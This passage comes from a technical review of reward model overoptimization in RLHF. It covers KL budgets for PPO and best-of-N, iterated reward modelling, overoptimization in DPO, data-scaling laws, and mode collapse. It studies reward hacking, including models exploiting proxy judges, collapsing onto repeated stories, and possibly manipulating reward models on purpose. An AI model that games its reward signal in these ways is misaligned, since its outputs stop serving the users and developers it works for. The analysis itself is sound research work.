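PPO used far more KL than best-of-N, both to reach its peak gold reward and to go past it. Without a penalty, its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while the KL of best-of-N grows only with the logarithm of N. Some of PPO's KL presumably comes from changes to the responses that affect neither reward. The KL at which best-of-N peaks therefore can't serve as the KL budget for a PPO run. Gao and colleagues found the two methods much more alike when they plotted gold reward against proxy reward. PPO needed more proxy reward at first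 to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward peaked higher.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, adding a KL penalty to PPO gave more proxy reward at the same distance, as expected if the penalty brings the model closer to the ideal frontier. But the curve of gold reward against distance stayed the same, so the extra proxy reward was all error. The penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping the run earlier. Lambert, however, writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that their finding may depend heavily on the training settings. If it holds, a developer could run PPO without a penalty, save copies of the model during training and choose among them afterwards.

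### Repeated rounds of reward modelling

Developers can also collect new comparisons on the trained model's responses, train a new reward model on them, and continue. The PPO curve gives an estimate of the benefit. Suppose that k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, that a and b stay the same, and that the values of d add up across rounds. Each round then gains (d/k)(a − b ln(d/k)), and the total is

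gold gain = d(a − b ln d + b ln k)

Splitting the same total distance into k rounds therefore adds b × d × ln k. With the made-up PPO coefficients and d = 7.39, the gain is 1.48 with one round, 2.50 with two and 3.53 with four.

Theory supports the assumption that d adds up at least when rewards are normally distributed and the optimiser is ideal. In that case d is proportional to 1/λ, and the values of 1/λ add when one tilts repeatedly by the same reward. But under the formula, the gain also grows without limit as k increases, because the slope is infinite near zero. If each round followed the best-of-N form instead, the total would be d(a − bd/k), which never exceeds a × d. More rounds would then remove the error that grows with distance but leave the loss from noise. Gao and colleagues accept that their formula can hold only up to some number of rounds.

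Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, with proxy reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 prompts. After one round, gold reward fell below zero beyond about 200 nats from the base model. After four rounds that each restarted from the base model, gold reward stayed positive at large distances. Training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far worked best, and most of the benefit came within the first three rounds.

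The formula describes a model that continues from where the previous round ended. When Wolf and colleagues started each round from the latest model, its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The model had already overoptimized in the early rounds, and its responses had become too uniform for further training to repair. The formula assumes that more rounds means a shorter distance in each one, but every round here ran for 6,000 steps, so this isn't quite a fair test. Still, the experiment suggests that new comparisons help most when the developer also discards the overoptimized model.

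### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Some popular methods skip the reward model and train directly on people's choices. The best known is direct preference optimization, or DPO. Its starting point is the tilted distribution, whose formula one can solve for the reward: r(y) equals λ ln(π(y)/π0(y)) plus a constant. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry formula cancels the constant, and the chance that an annotator prefers response 1 to response 2 becomes

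1 / (1 + exp(−λ[ln(π(y₁)/π0(y₁)) − ln(π(y₂)/π0(y₂))]))

DPO adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. There is no separate proxy for the model to exploit, so it isn't obvious that overoptimization should occur.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found overoptimization in DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same log-ratios. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of λ. Instead of a gold reward, they used the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to a reference summary from the dataset. This win rate generally rose and then fell as the trained models moved further from the base model. Many of the runs that moved furthest did best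 after only a quarter of one pass through the data. IPO stayed closer to the base and overoptimized less, and with the largest model its win rate declined little or not at all.

The PPO curve fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in K. But the best-of-N form, a quadratic in d, fitted about as well. The evidence that the win rate rises and then falls is therefore stronger than the evidence for the logarithmic term in the PPO curve.

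Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to comparisons that don't fully determine the trained distribution. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with equal base probabilities, and the data consists of two comparisons between the first and second responses, with opposite results. The best fit then requires only that these two responses stay equally likely. The third, which no annotator has seen, can have any probability from zero to almost one. The same data and λ are therefore consistent with any distance from the base distribution between zero and nearly 1.1 nats. An explicit KL penalty gives the optimum a single distance at each λ, but in DPO with limited data, λ only partly determines the distance, so a developer has to measure it.

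The comparisons in that experiment were fixed in advance. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) instead applied DPO to new pairs of stories that the model generated during training, with another language model judging each pair. All the models came from the Qwen3 family. The gold judge had 32 billion parameters and was trained on Reddit votes on stories. The proxy judges had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and learned from the gold judge. Results are in Elo points, as in chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

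In one run, a 4-billion-parameter model trained against a judge of the same size that reasoned before each verdict. Between steps 320 and 460, the model's rating by this proxy judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating by the gold judge fell from 803 to 501. At those ratings, the gold judge would prefer the step-320 version's story about 85% of the time. Accuracy on a fixed test set was again a poor guide to what happens under optimisation. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on the test set, but in seven of eight comparisons, judges that gave a verdict without reasoning produced models with a higher peak gold rating.

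A smaller λ gave a higher gold rating over most of the range tested, from 0.1 down to 0.002, and the smallest value did best. The results did not show the penalty becoming too weak at any of these values. However, the recorded KL values had been smoothed, and Raychev and colleagues chose not to fit a law relating gold reward to KL.

### Does a budget carry over to a larger model?

Gao and colleagues compared base models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger model started with a higher gold reward and gained less, but both models' gold rewards peaked at nearly the same distance, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold. If this pattern holds generally, developers could find a budget with a small model and use it for a large one.

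Later results are less encouraging. In the experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, the smallest model moved furthest from its base at a given λ and overoptimized almost at once. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compares models more directly, at similar distances. It trained Pythia models with an objective that has no KL penalty. The models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters were stable at distances where the 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized severely, so there was no consistent trend with size.

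Raychev and colleagues found that gold ratings peaked sooner for larger models when the judge reasoned before its verdict. The 8-billion-parameter model peaked around step 130, the 4-billion-parameter model around step 320, and the two smaller models near the end of training. These are training steps rather than nats, so the larger models may have moved away from the base model faster. With judges that didn't reason, larger models reached higher gold ratings. The evidence as a whole doesn't justify transferring a budget from one model to another without a new test.

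### Finding the stopping point from a sample

If gold scores are available for a sample of base responses, a developer can estimate the peak before optimising. Khalaf and colleagues' procedure, HedgeTune, does this for methods that draw several responses and select one by its proxy score. It replaces each proxy score with its percentile u among base responses and records the gold reward at each percentile. Under best-of-N, u has density N u^(N−1), so the average gold reward for any N is a weighted average over the sample. HedgeTune then finds the N at which this average stops rising, which is where the covariance of gold reward and ln u is zero. The condition for the tilted distribution is the same, except that it uses the proxy reward instead of ln u.

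The same procedure works for Best-of-Poisson, in which N is one plus a Poisson variable with mean μ. Averaging the best-of-N densities over N gives

(1 + μu) exp(μ(u − 1))

When rewards are uniformly distributed, the method's distribution has the same exponential factor as a tilted distribution with λ = 1/μ, which helps explain why the two are so close. The single parameter μ controls how far the method moves from the base. Soft best-of-N, the randomised version of best-of-N, lets a developer keep N fixed and adjust λ instead.

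Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy correct except among its top-scoring responses, where a higher proxy score meant a lower gold reward. Even when this affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-N with the best λ achieved about 10% more gold reward than ordinary best-of-N from around 50 draws onwards. In a more realistic test, they trained small proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger reward model, some with a quarter of the labels wrong. Tuning N or λ avoided the fall in cases where gold reward rose and then fell, but the base model itself was the best choice when the proxy was misleading from the start.

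Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that the average gold reward has at most one turning point as N increases, whatever the gold reward. This is too general. Suppose users give a value of 1 to responses between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy score and to those above the 99th, and zero to the rest. The average gold reward under best-of-N is then

0.9^N − 0.5^N + 1 − 0.99^N

The curve rises from 0.41 at N = 1 to 0.63 at N = 3, falls to 0.29 at N = 25, and then climbs towards 1. The conclusion holds if gold reward changes direction at most once as the proxy percentile rises. Otherwise, a developer should compute the whole curve rather than accept the first peak.

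The larger obstacle is the number of gold scores required. Choi and colleagues give (2N − 1)/N² as the share of a sample that remains useful after reweighting it to imitate best-of-N. At N = 1,000, a sample of 10,000 gold-scored responses to a prompt has an effective size of only about 20. Collecting that many scores is practical with a larger reward model but not with human raters.

Choi and colleagues tested how far human ratings can rise, using existing collections in which several people had rated the same summaries, translations or stories. They estimated A and B from 30% of the items, then predicted how average human ratings would change as they reweighted the other 70% towards high proxy scores. At 0.1 nats, the average rating of the summaries rose by 0.215 points, and the predictions were off by 0.017 on average. Predictions using A alone were off by 0.031. This confirms the square-root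 start of the curve and its first correction when human ratings are the gold standard. But 0.1 nats is less than the distance of ordinary best-of-2, which is too short to tell whether human ratings eventually fall.

They also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO, using a separate reward model to simulate the true reward. At an average distance of 0.04 nats from the base, the model gained 0.021 in reward, half the 0.042 that an ideal optimiser would have gained. The formula for an ideal optimiser can therefore overstate the gain from training by a factor of two, even close to the base.

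### What a simulated gold reward cannot show

One prompt in the original experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten draws, best-of-N chose the correct answer, "A sponge". With a hundred, it chose a description of a tornado, because the proxy scored it much higher. The gold model correctly scored the tornado well below the sponge. With 30,000 draws, best-of-N chose a pothole, described as a "structural vulnerability", and the gold model scored that above the sponge.

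The experiment uses the gold reward model's score as the measure of real quality, even though that model has errors of its own. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation, since they measure the gap between the proxy and the gold model but not the gap between the gold model and what people want. The proxy and gold models also resemble each other. If both score confident answers too highly, optimising for confidence raises both scores even when the responses don't improve, so the gold score peaks later than real quality does. The gold model can also become unreliable on responses far from its training data, so a fall in its score doesn't necessarily mean that the responses got worse.

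Changing the gold judge can change the result. Raychev and colleagues found that judges without reasoning produced better models than judges with reasoning. They then asked a much larger Qwen3 model to compare 80 pairs of stories, with one story from each kind of training. It preferred the story from the model trained with a non-reasoning judge in 42 pairs, which is close to chance. The original gold judge gave its verdicts without reasoning, so it may have favoured models trained by similar judges. A judge that sees only one or two stories at a time also can't detect repetition across stories. One highly rated model began 94% of its stories with the same line.

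Stronger and more varied judges reduce the problem. Two recent experiments use rubric-based rewards, in which a judge checks a list of criteria one by one. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the model every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family, and treats a growing gap between their scores as a sign of reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and counts a criterion as met only if all three agree. Each panel member agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. But the panel applies the same rubric as the training judge, so it can't detect anything the rubric leaves out.

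Lambert also describes a check that needs no simulated gold reward. Developers who have human comparisons can split them in half, train one reward model on each half, optimise the language model against the first reward model, and track its score under the second. This reveals errors that come from the particular comparisons in one half, but not a preference for long answers that all the annotators share.

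The original experiment also used models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues expected that more capable systems might do so, and warned that their curves might then no longer hold.

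## How much preference data a larger budget needs

How far a developer can safely push a model depends on the reward model's accuracy, which depends partly on how many comparisons it learned from. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but found no clean law for the effect. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias argue that the best achievable gain grows as the square root of the budget K or of ln M, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons. If so, the budget should grow with ln M.

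### Choosing from a list

Their theory treats reward training as choosing from a long list of possible responses. Each response has a gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a given prompt, each response is an admissible answer with probability p, independently of the others. Annotators compare M pairs of responses, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or the prompt. The base model chooses an admissible answer without regard to reward, so its average reward is μ. The trained model can also use the comparisons, but its choices must stay within K nats of the base model's on average.

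A response has the same reward for every prompt it can answer, so comparisons from old prompts can help with a new one. How much they help depends on p, the probability that a response is a possible answer to a given prompt. Every comparison is relevant to every prompt when p is 1, but when p is 0.001, only about one compared response in a thousand is a possible answer to the next prompt.

### Two ceilings on the gain

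Aouad and colleagues prove that

gain ≤ σ√( 2 min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

The part with K is the sub-Gaussian ceiling again. The reward of the base model's choice is normally distributed, so no model within K nats of the base model can gain more than σ√(2K) in expected reward, however much data it has.

The part with M comes from counting candidates. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of these are admissible. The comparisons provide no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gives an average reward of μ. Let R be the gold reward, and let Z be the highest value of R − μ among the admissible responses that annotators compared, or zero if none of them has a reward above μ. The gain can't exceed the average of Z.

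For any positive t, exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t(R − μ)) over those responses. Each term in the sum averages exp(t²σ²/2), so

average of exp(tZ) ≤ (1 + 2pM) × exp(t²σ²/2)

The exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponential. Taking logarithms and dividing by t therefore gives

gain ≤ ln(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

Choosing the best t gives σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), which is the sub-Gaussian ceiling with ln(1 + 2pM) in place of K.

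The ceiling depends only on how many candidates the developer knows anything about, not on what the annotators reported about them. It would be the same if they had recorded the exact gold reward of every response they saw, and it also holds for noisy labels.

The square root has an older source in statistics. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, studied analysts who compute many noisy estimates and report the most striking one. They proved that the reported value overstates the truth by at most σ√(2I) on average, where I is the mutual information between the choice and the estimates. For an analyst who picks the largest of 2,000 independent normal estimates, I is ln 2,000 = 7.6 nats, so the bound is 3.9 standard errors. Picking at random from the top ten reduces I to ln 200 = 5.3 nats and the bound to 3.3 standard errors. The analyst's bias and the developer's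 gain follow the same formula because both come from selecting high values.

### Getting close to the ceiling

To show that the law has the right form, Aouad and colleagues give a method that achieves it up to a constant factor. The method compares every pair among about √(2M) responses, which uses at most M comparisons and reveals their full ranking. For each prompt, it draws about exp(K) of the admissible responses from this group, or all of them if there are fewer, and returns the highest-ranked, which is best-of-N with a known ranking. The distance from a base model that picks uniformly among those admissible responses is at most the logarithm of the number drawn, so it stays within K nats. When K is below ln 2, which doesn't allow two full draws, the method picks a random pair and returns the better response with probability (1 + √K)/2.

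As K and p√(2M) both become large, the gain approaches at least

σ√( 2 min{ K, ln(p√(2M)) } )

Comparing every pair covers only √(2M) responses, whereas the ceiling allows for 2M, so the logarithm in this method's formula grows half as fast. The two formulas differ by a factor of at most √2 in the limit, but by more at realistic dataset sizes. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.1, the method ranks 774 responses, of which about 77 are admissible. The best of those 77 is about 2.4σ above average, compared with a ceiling of 4.7σ.

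When labels are noisy, the method ranks responses by the share of comparisons they win. The proven bound on the loss from noise is very loose. If a response that leads by σ has a 73% chance of winning a comparison, the bound falls below σ only after about 10⁷⁰ comparisons. The real loss should be far smaller, because with 774 responses each share of wins has a standard error of less than two percentage points.

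### The budget rule

The budget K should therefore grow like ln(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and the data can't support any more gain from a larger one. But calculating a specific budget requires p, which nobody knows for a real reward model. The table gives the budget, in nats, at which the ceiling stops rising, and the corresponding figure for the all-pairs method.

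| p | Ceiling, M = 600 | Ceiling, M = 300,000 | All pairs, M = 300,000 | Rise in the data ceiling on gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 37% |
| 0.1 | 4.8 | 11.0 | 4.3 | 51% |
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 8.7 | 2.0 | 84% |

With 300,000 comparisons, the recommended budget could therefore be anywhere from 2 to 13 nats.

Aouad and colleagues' theorem implies only a plateau when the budget grows faster than ln(pM), although they also write that such growth risks overoptimization. K is a cap, so a model with a larger budget need not use the extra nats. The proxy in their construction is the expected gold reward given the comparisons, so every model's average proxy reward equals its average gold reward, and raising the proxy can't lower the gold reward.

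A real reward model can also have systematic errors that more comparisons don't correct. In the earlier length example, removing random noise from the proxy lowered the best budget from 4 nats to 2. So more data can lower the best budget, contrary to the rule.

### A bound that allows gold reward to fall

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) starts from the reward model's error instead of the number of comparisons. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the base model's responses. Best-of-N can make any response at most N times as probable as it was in the base model, so the mean squared error on the selected responses is at most Nε². The average error is then at most √N × ε, a bound that grows with N.

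Drawing more responses also makes it likelier that at least one of them is good. To compete with a chosen target model, best-of-N needs roughly C draws, where C is 1 plus the target's chi-squared divergence from the base model. Leaving out logarithmic factors and the range of the rewards, the shortfall from the target is at most a constant times

C/N + √N × ε

This is smallest when N is proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3). Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss grows like √N × ε, so the fall isn't just the result of a loose bound.

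If ε² shrinks in proportion to 1/M, as it does in many simple estimation problems, the best N grows as the cube root of M. The best budget therefore grows as a third of ln M, which is again logarithmic but slower. Huang and colleagues prove a better guarantee when each response's probability under the target is at most a fixed multiple of its probability under the base model. In that case the best N grows only with ln(1/ε), so the budget hardly needs to change.

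They also propose a method that accepts responses with a probability proportional to how far their score exceeds a cutoff. This approximates the optimum under a chi-squared penalty, and the method's guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell, while this method's did not fall.

### The experiment

To test their law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model from the Llama-Nemotron series as a simulated gold reward, and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. They took 1,000 prompts that people had written to chatbots, sampled 600 responses to each from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and split each set of responses into 300 separate pairs. The full dataset had 300,000 comparisons, and smaller datasets had fewer prompts, down to two prompts and 600 comparisons.

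They then generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold gain that best-of-N reached at any N up to 8,192. They repeated the analysis with the tilted distribution, which they approximated by reweighting the same responses. They used the gold model's exact labels in some runs and drew labels at random from the Bradley–Terry formula in others, which changed 33.6% of them.

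For each setting, they fitted a + b × f(M) to the peak gains of ten proxies trained on different amounts of data, trying four functions f. The table gives R², the share of the variation in peak gain that each fit explains, for four of the ten settings.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | √(ln M) | ln M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
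| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | Exact | Tilted | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

Gains clearly grow far more slowly than √M, but it is much less clear whether they follow √(ln M) or ln M. For the smallest proxy, ln M fits almost as well as √(ln M) with exact labels and slightly better with noisy ones, but the differences are not statistically significant. For both larger proxies, the tests favour √(ln M) with exact labels.

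The two functions are hard to tell apart because they have nearly the same shape over this range. If the square-root law held perfectly, a fit using ln M would still have an R² of about 0.998. A small amount of noise is enough to change which function fits better.

### What the fits leave open

The free intercept a makes the test easier to pass, because the data need only lie on a straight line against √(ln M). Without the intercept, and with p left out, the law predicts that going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the peak gain by √(ln 300,000 / ln 600), or 1.40. Doubling the gain at 300,000 comparisons would take 300,000⁴ comparisons, or about 8 × 10²¹. With the intercept, the line can imply an increase much larger or smaller than 40% for the same 500-fold increase in data.

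The experiment also doesn't match the theory's account of why data helps. None of the test responses appeared in the training comparisons, and in the theory a response that nobody has compared offers no gain. Even if the test responses had been in the training data, the winner of a single comparison is on average only 0.56σ better than a random response, so in the theory no number of separate pairs could raise the gain above 0.56σ.

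The gains in the experiment must therefore come from generalisation, with the reward model learning features of good answers that carry over to new prompts. For example, if more data raises the proxy's correlation with the gold reward, the gain at a fixed distance rises too. The √(ln M) curve may describe that improvement well even if the theory doesn't explain it.

The number of prompts and the number of training updates also grew with M. Every prompt had 300 comparisons, so the results don't show what happens when a developer collects more comparisons on the same prompts. The reward model was updated once per 600 comparisons, so it had one update at the smallest size and 500 at the largest. The extra updates alone probably don't explain the gains, since Gao and colleagues found that four passes over the same comparisons gave no higher gold score than one.

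The budget rule remains untested. An appendix plots gold reward against N for four dataset sizes, but Aouad and colleagues fit no law to the position of the peak. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons should move the peak by up to 6.2 nats if K follows ln M, and by half that if it follows the all-pairs method. The argument from reward-model error, with ε² proportional to 1/M, gives a shift of about 2.1 nats. Since 8,192 draws reach only about 8 nats, a 6.2-nat shift would fit within that range only if the peak for 600 comparisons came at 16 draws or fewer.

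Nor did they train a language model against the proxies, and a budget for best-of-N doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning.

Training on human comparisons may also give different results from training on a single gold model's labels. *WorldPM* (2025) reports on reward models of up to 72 billion parameters trained on 15 million preference examples from public forums. With more data, the models kept getting better at spotting deceptive answers, but their scores on tests of subjective preference showed no such trend. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a reward model trained on all the popular open preference datasets combined did worse than one trained on a curated mixture. The number of comparisons is therefore only a partial measure of how useful a dataset is for training.

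### Feedback as a limited channel

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, models feedback as a channel with two stages. A person's values first shape a judgment, and the person then expresses that judgment as a label or comment. Each stage can carry only so much information, and the narrower one limits the whole. Suppose the learner must work out which of V equally likely targets the person has in mind, and feedback carries at most C nats about it. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then gives

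chance of error ≥ 1 − (C + ln 2)/ln V

With 1,024 possible targets, identifying one takes 10 bits. If feedback carries 4 bits, the learner is wrong at least half the time.

Cao concludes that more labels alone can't lower this limit, and that further optimisation then fits quirks of the feedback. In the proof, though, each target has only one piece of feedback, and the rest of the dataset concerns other targets. If several people give independent feedback on the same target, the information can add up. Three such pieces could together carry 12 bits, which would remove the limit.

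The limit persists when every annotator misses the same thing. If none of them can tell a correct proof from a convincing wrong one, a million labels won't be enough to learn the difference. The rule from Aouad and colleagues doesn't cover this case because it assumes independent errors, which average out over many comparisons.

### When optimising a poor reward is worse than doing nothing

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study a similar selection problem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, but with a very capable agent that maximises a fixed reward over a huge range of outcomes. They ask how much information about people's true preferences the reward must contain for the result to be acceptable.

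In their model, unlike in the theory of Aouad and colleagues, strongly optimising a meaningless reward is much worse than acting at random. A robot with an untrained controller falls over and does little harm, but a superintelligent robot that pursues an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world. In the theory of Aouad and colleagues, a model that optimises a meaningless reward still earns μ, the same as the base model, so having too little data can waste effort but never does damage.

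Marklund and colleagues assume that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, and that the agent can bring about any given outcome with probability at most α, averaged over possible environments. The number of bits the reward must contain is then at least

(1/α) × KL( v ‖ u )

Here v is the lowest acceptable average value, and u is roughly the value from optimising a meaningless reward, plus an allowance for its variability. The KL term compares two coin flips that come up heads with probabilities v and u. The factor 1/α appears because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible, so they must identify good ones for many different situations. With v = 0.5, u = 0.01 and α = 1/1,000,000, the reward must contain at least 2.3 million bits, which would take at least 2.3 million yes-or-no comparisons.

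Generalisation could greatly reduce this figure. If outcomes fall into known groups with equal rewards, α becomes the chance that the agent can reach a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may not help, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. At the opposite extreme, if each outcome in a group of a million were possible independently with probability one in a million, the agent could reach the group 63% of the time, and the requirement would fall from 2.3 million bits to about four.

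They also prove that a reward with very little information can be useful if a KL penalty keeps the agent close to harmless behaviour. For any positive number of bits, some reward gives a better average result than the best uninformed policy when the penalty is strict enough. This requires that some of the equally good uninformed policies turn out better than others. The theorem doesn't establish how strict the penalty has to be.

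## Loss of diversity: what the formulas predict and what experiments find

Developers use a KL penalty partly to keep a model's responses varied, so that it doesn't answer every request for a story with the same story, even if that story scores highly. The formulas predict how much variety an ideal optimiser loses at a given distance from the base model, but in experiments, real training often reduces variety far more.

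### How distance and entropy are linked

The logarithm in the KL divergence splits into two parts:

KL(π ‖ π0) = Σ π(y) ln π(y) − Σ π(y) ln π0(y)

The first sum is minus the trained model's entropy. The second, with its minus sign, is the cross-entropy to the base model. This is the average of −ln π0(y) over the trained model's responses, and it is large when the base model would rarely give those responses. Rearranging gives

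entropy after training = cross-entropy to the base model − K

Before training, K is zero and the cross-entropy equals the base model's own entropy. Therefore

entropy lost = K − rise in cross-entropy

The exchange rate between distance and entropy depends on the base model, as three invented cases show.

| Base model | After training | K (nats) | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
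| 1,000 equally likely responses | Ten of them, equally likely | 4.61 | 6.91 | 2.30 |
| One wrong answer at 90%, ten correct ones at 1% each | Only the correct ones | 2.30 | 0.56 | 2.30 |
| One response at 50%, 1,000 others at 0.05% each | Only the first | 0.69 | 4.15 | 0 |

In the first case the base model is uniform, so every response has the same −ln π0(y) and the cross-entropy can't change. Each nat of distance therefore lowers entropy by exactly one nat. In the second case entropy rises, because training removes a wrong answer that the base model nearly always gave. Entropy also rose slightly under best-of-2 in the rice example.

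The third case matters most for choosing a budget. The model moves only 0.69 nats from the base model in KL but loses 4.15 nats of entropy, because it concentrates on one response that the base model already favoured. A cap on KL therefore doesn't limit the loss of entropy to the same number of nats.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same identity to argue that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in which a model's output concentrates on one or a few kinds of response. Multiplying the identity by λ splits the penalty into a bonus of λ per nat of entropy and a bonus for responses that are likely under the base model. The paper adds, correctly, that the optimum gives every response a positive probability if the base model does, but that probability can be far too small to matter.

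### The odds rule

To see how small, divide the tilted distribution's formula for one response by its formula for another. The normalising constant cancels:

π_λ(y₁)/π_λ(y₂) = π0(y₁)/π0(y₂) × exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/λ )

The odds between two responses in the tuned model are their base odds multiplied by the exponential of their reward difference divided by λ. With λ = 0.1 and a difference of 0.5, the factor is exp(5), or about 148. If the base model gave the two responses equally often, the tuned model gives the higher-reward one in 99.3% of the cases where it gives either.

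GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, work out the effect of λ = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting. At that setting, a reward difference of 0.1 changes the odds between two responses by a factor of about 10⁴³. If the score comes from a learned reward model, a difference of 0.1 may be noise, but the optimum still concentrates on whichever response scored higher.

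The rule also gives the λ at which a rarer but better response becomes as likely as a common one. In an example from GX-Chen and colleagues, the common response has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the base model, and the better one has a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The two are equally likely when λ is 0.25/1.90, or 0.13. At λ = 0.15 the common response is slightly more likely. At 0.10 the better one is 1.8 times as likely as the common one, and at 0.01 it is about ten billion times as likely.

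If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and λ drops out. Suppose the base model gives one correct answer 15 times as often as another. The optimal model keeps that ratio, whether the penalty is strict or nearly zero. Making the two answers equally likely would raise the entropy among correct answers from 0.23 to 0.69 nats, but it would also move the model 0.73 nats further from the base. In this case, staying close to the base model conflicts with giving varied answers.

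### Is the usual objective designed to collapse?

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the optimum of the usual objective lacks diversity, so even a perfect optimiser would lose it. They call a distribution diverse if every high-reward response has a high probability. The optimum fails this test in two common situations: when rewards differ and λ is small, and when rewards are equal but the base model gives one good response a much higher probability than the others.

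In the first situation, diversity does collapse, and under the odds rule only a larger λ or a different reward can prevent it. In the second, the optimum keeps the base model's imbalance among correct answers but doesn't make it worse. If the base model spreads its correct answers evenly, so does the optimum.

*SAGE* (2026) blurs this difference when it describes the optimum as sharpening the base model's common answers and suppressing its rare ones. Suppose the base model is right a quarter of the time and one unusual correct answer has a probability of 0.001. As λ goes to zero, the probability of that answer rises to 0.004, the same fourfold increase as for every other correct answer. The optimum never makes the unusual answer more likely relative to other correct answers, but it doesn't suppress that answer either.

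Reversing the penalty doesn't remove the imbalance either. Some developers penalise KL(π0 ‖ π), which averages over the base model's responses, in the hope that it will make the model cover all of them. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum is then

π(y) = λ π0(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where the constant Λ, which exceeds every reward, makes the probabilities sum to one. Responses with equal rewards again keep their base odds. Reward differences have a milder effect, though. For two responses that start out equally likely, a difference of 0.5 at λ = 0.1 gives odds of 10 to 1 instead of 148 to 1.

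To test their account, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output a random integer that is either 1 or 2. Either answer earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned zero. Across several penalties and random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up giving only one answer. In most of those runs it was "1", which the base model favoured.

The odds rule predicts a preference for "1" no stronger than the base model's. It can't explain why runs lost the other answer altogether, unless the base model hardly ever gave it, and it can't explain any run that settled on "2". So the experiment shows a collapse, but much of it seems to come from training rather than from the optimum.

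### Right-or-wrong rewards as the penalty vanishes

Dymetman examines the equal-reward case in detail. With right-or-wrong rewards, every model that is always right has the same average reward, whether it gives one correct answer or a thousand. An objective without a penalty therefore does not favor any of these models.

Even a tiny penalty breaks the tie. Let p be the base model's success rate, and let π_right be the base model conditioned on success, that is, with the wrong answers removed and the rest rescaled. On correct answers, π0(y) = p × π_right(y), so any model π that is always right satisfies

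KL(π ‖ π0) = KL(π ‖ π_right) + ln(1/p)

The last term is the same for all such models, so π_right is the one closest to the base model. As λ shrinks towards zero, the tilted distribution approaches π_right.

A real network may be unable to represent π_right, and a weak penalty can then favour a much narrower distribution. In one of Dymetman's examples, the base model gives three correct answers with probabilities 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and two wrong ones with 0.25 each. One candidate model is right 93% of the time and keeps the base model's proportions among the correct answers. Another is right 98% of the time but gives a single answer 88% of the time. The first is 0.44 nats from the base model and the second is 1.22. When λ is below about 0.064, the second model's extra five percentage points of accuracy outweigh its extra distance, so it has the higher free energy.

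Dymetman then trained a toy model that generates three tokens from a vocabulary of three. An output is correct if its first and last tokens match, as they do in nine of the 27 possible sequences. The model conditions its last token only on the middle one, so it can't represent π_right.

| λ | Entropy (nats) | What the trained model writes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | About 19 sequences, led by 000 at 37% |
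| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000, 111 and 222, together 97% |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000, 97% of the time |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000, 99.6% of the time |

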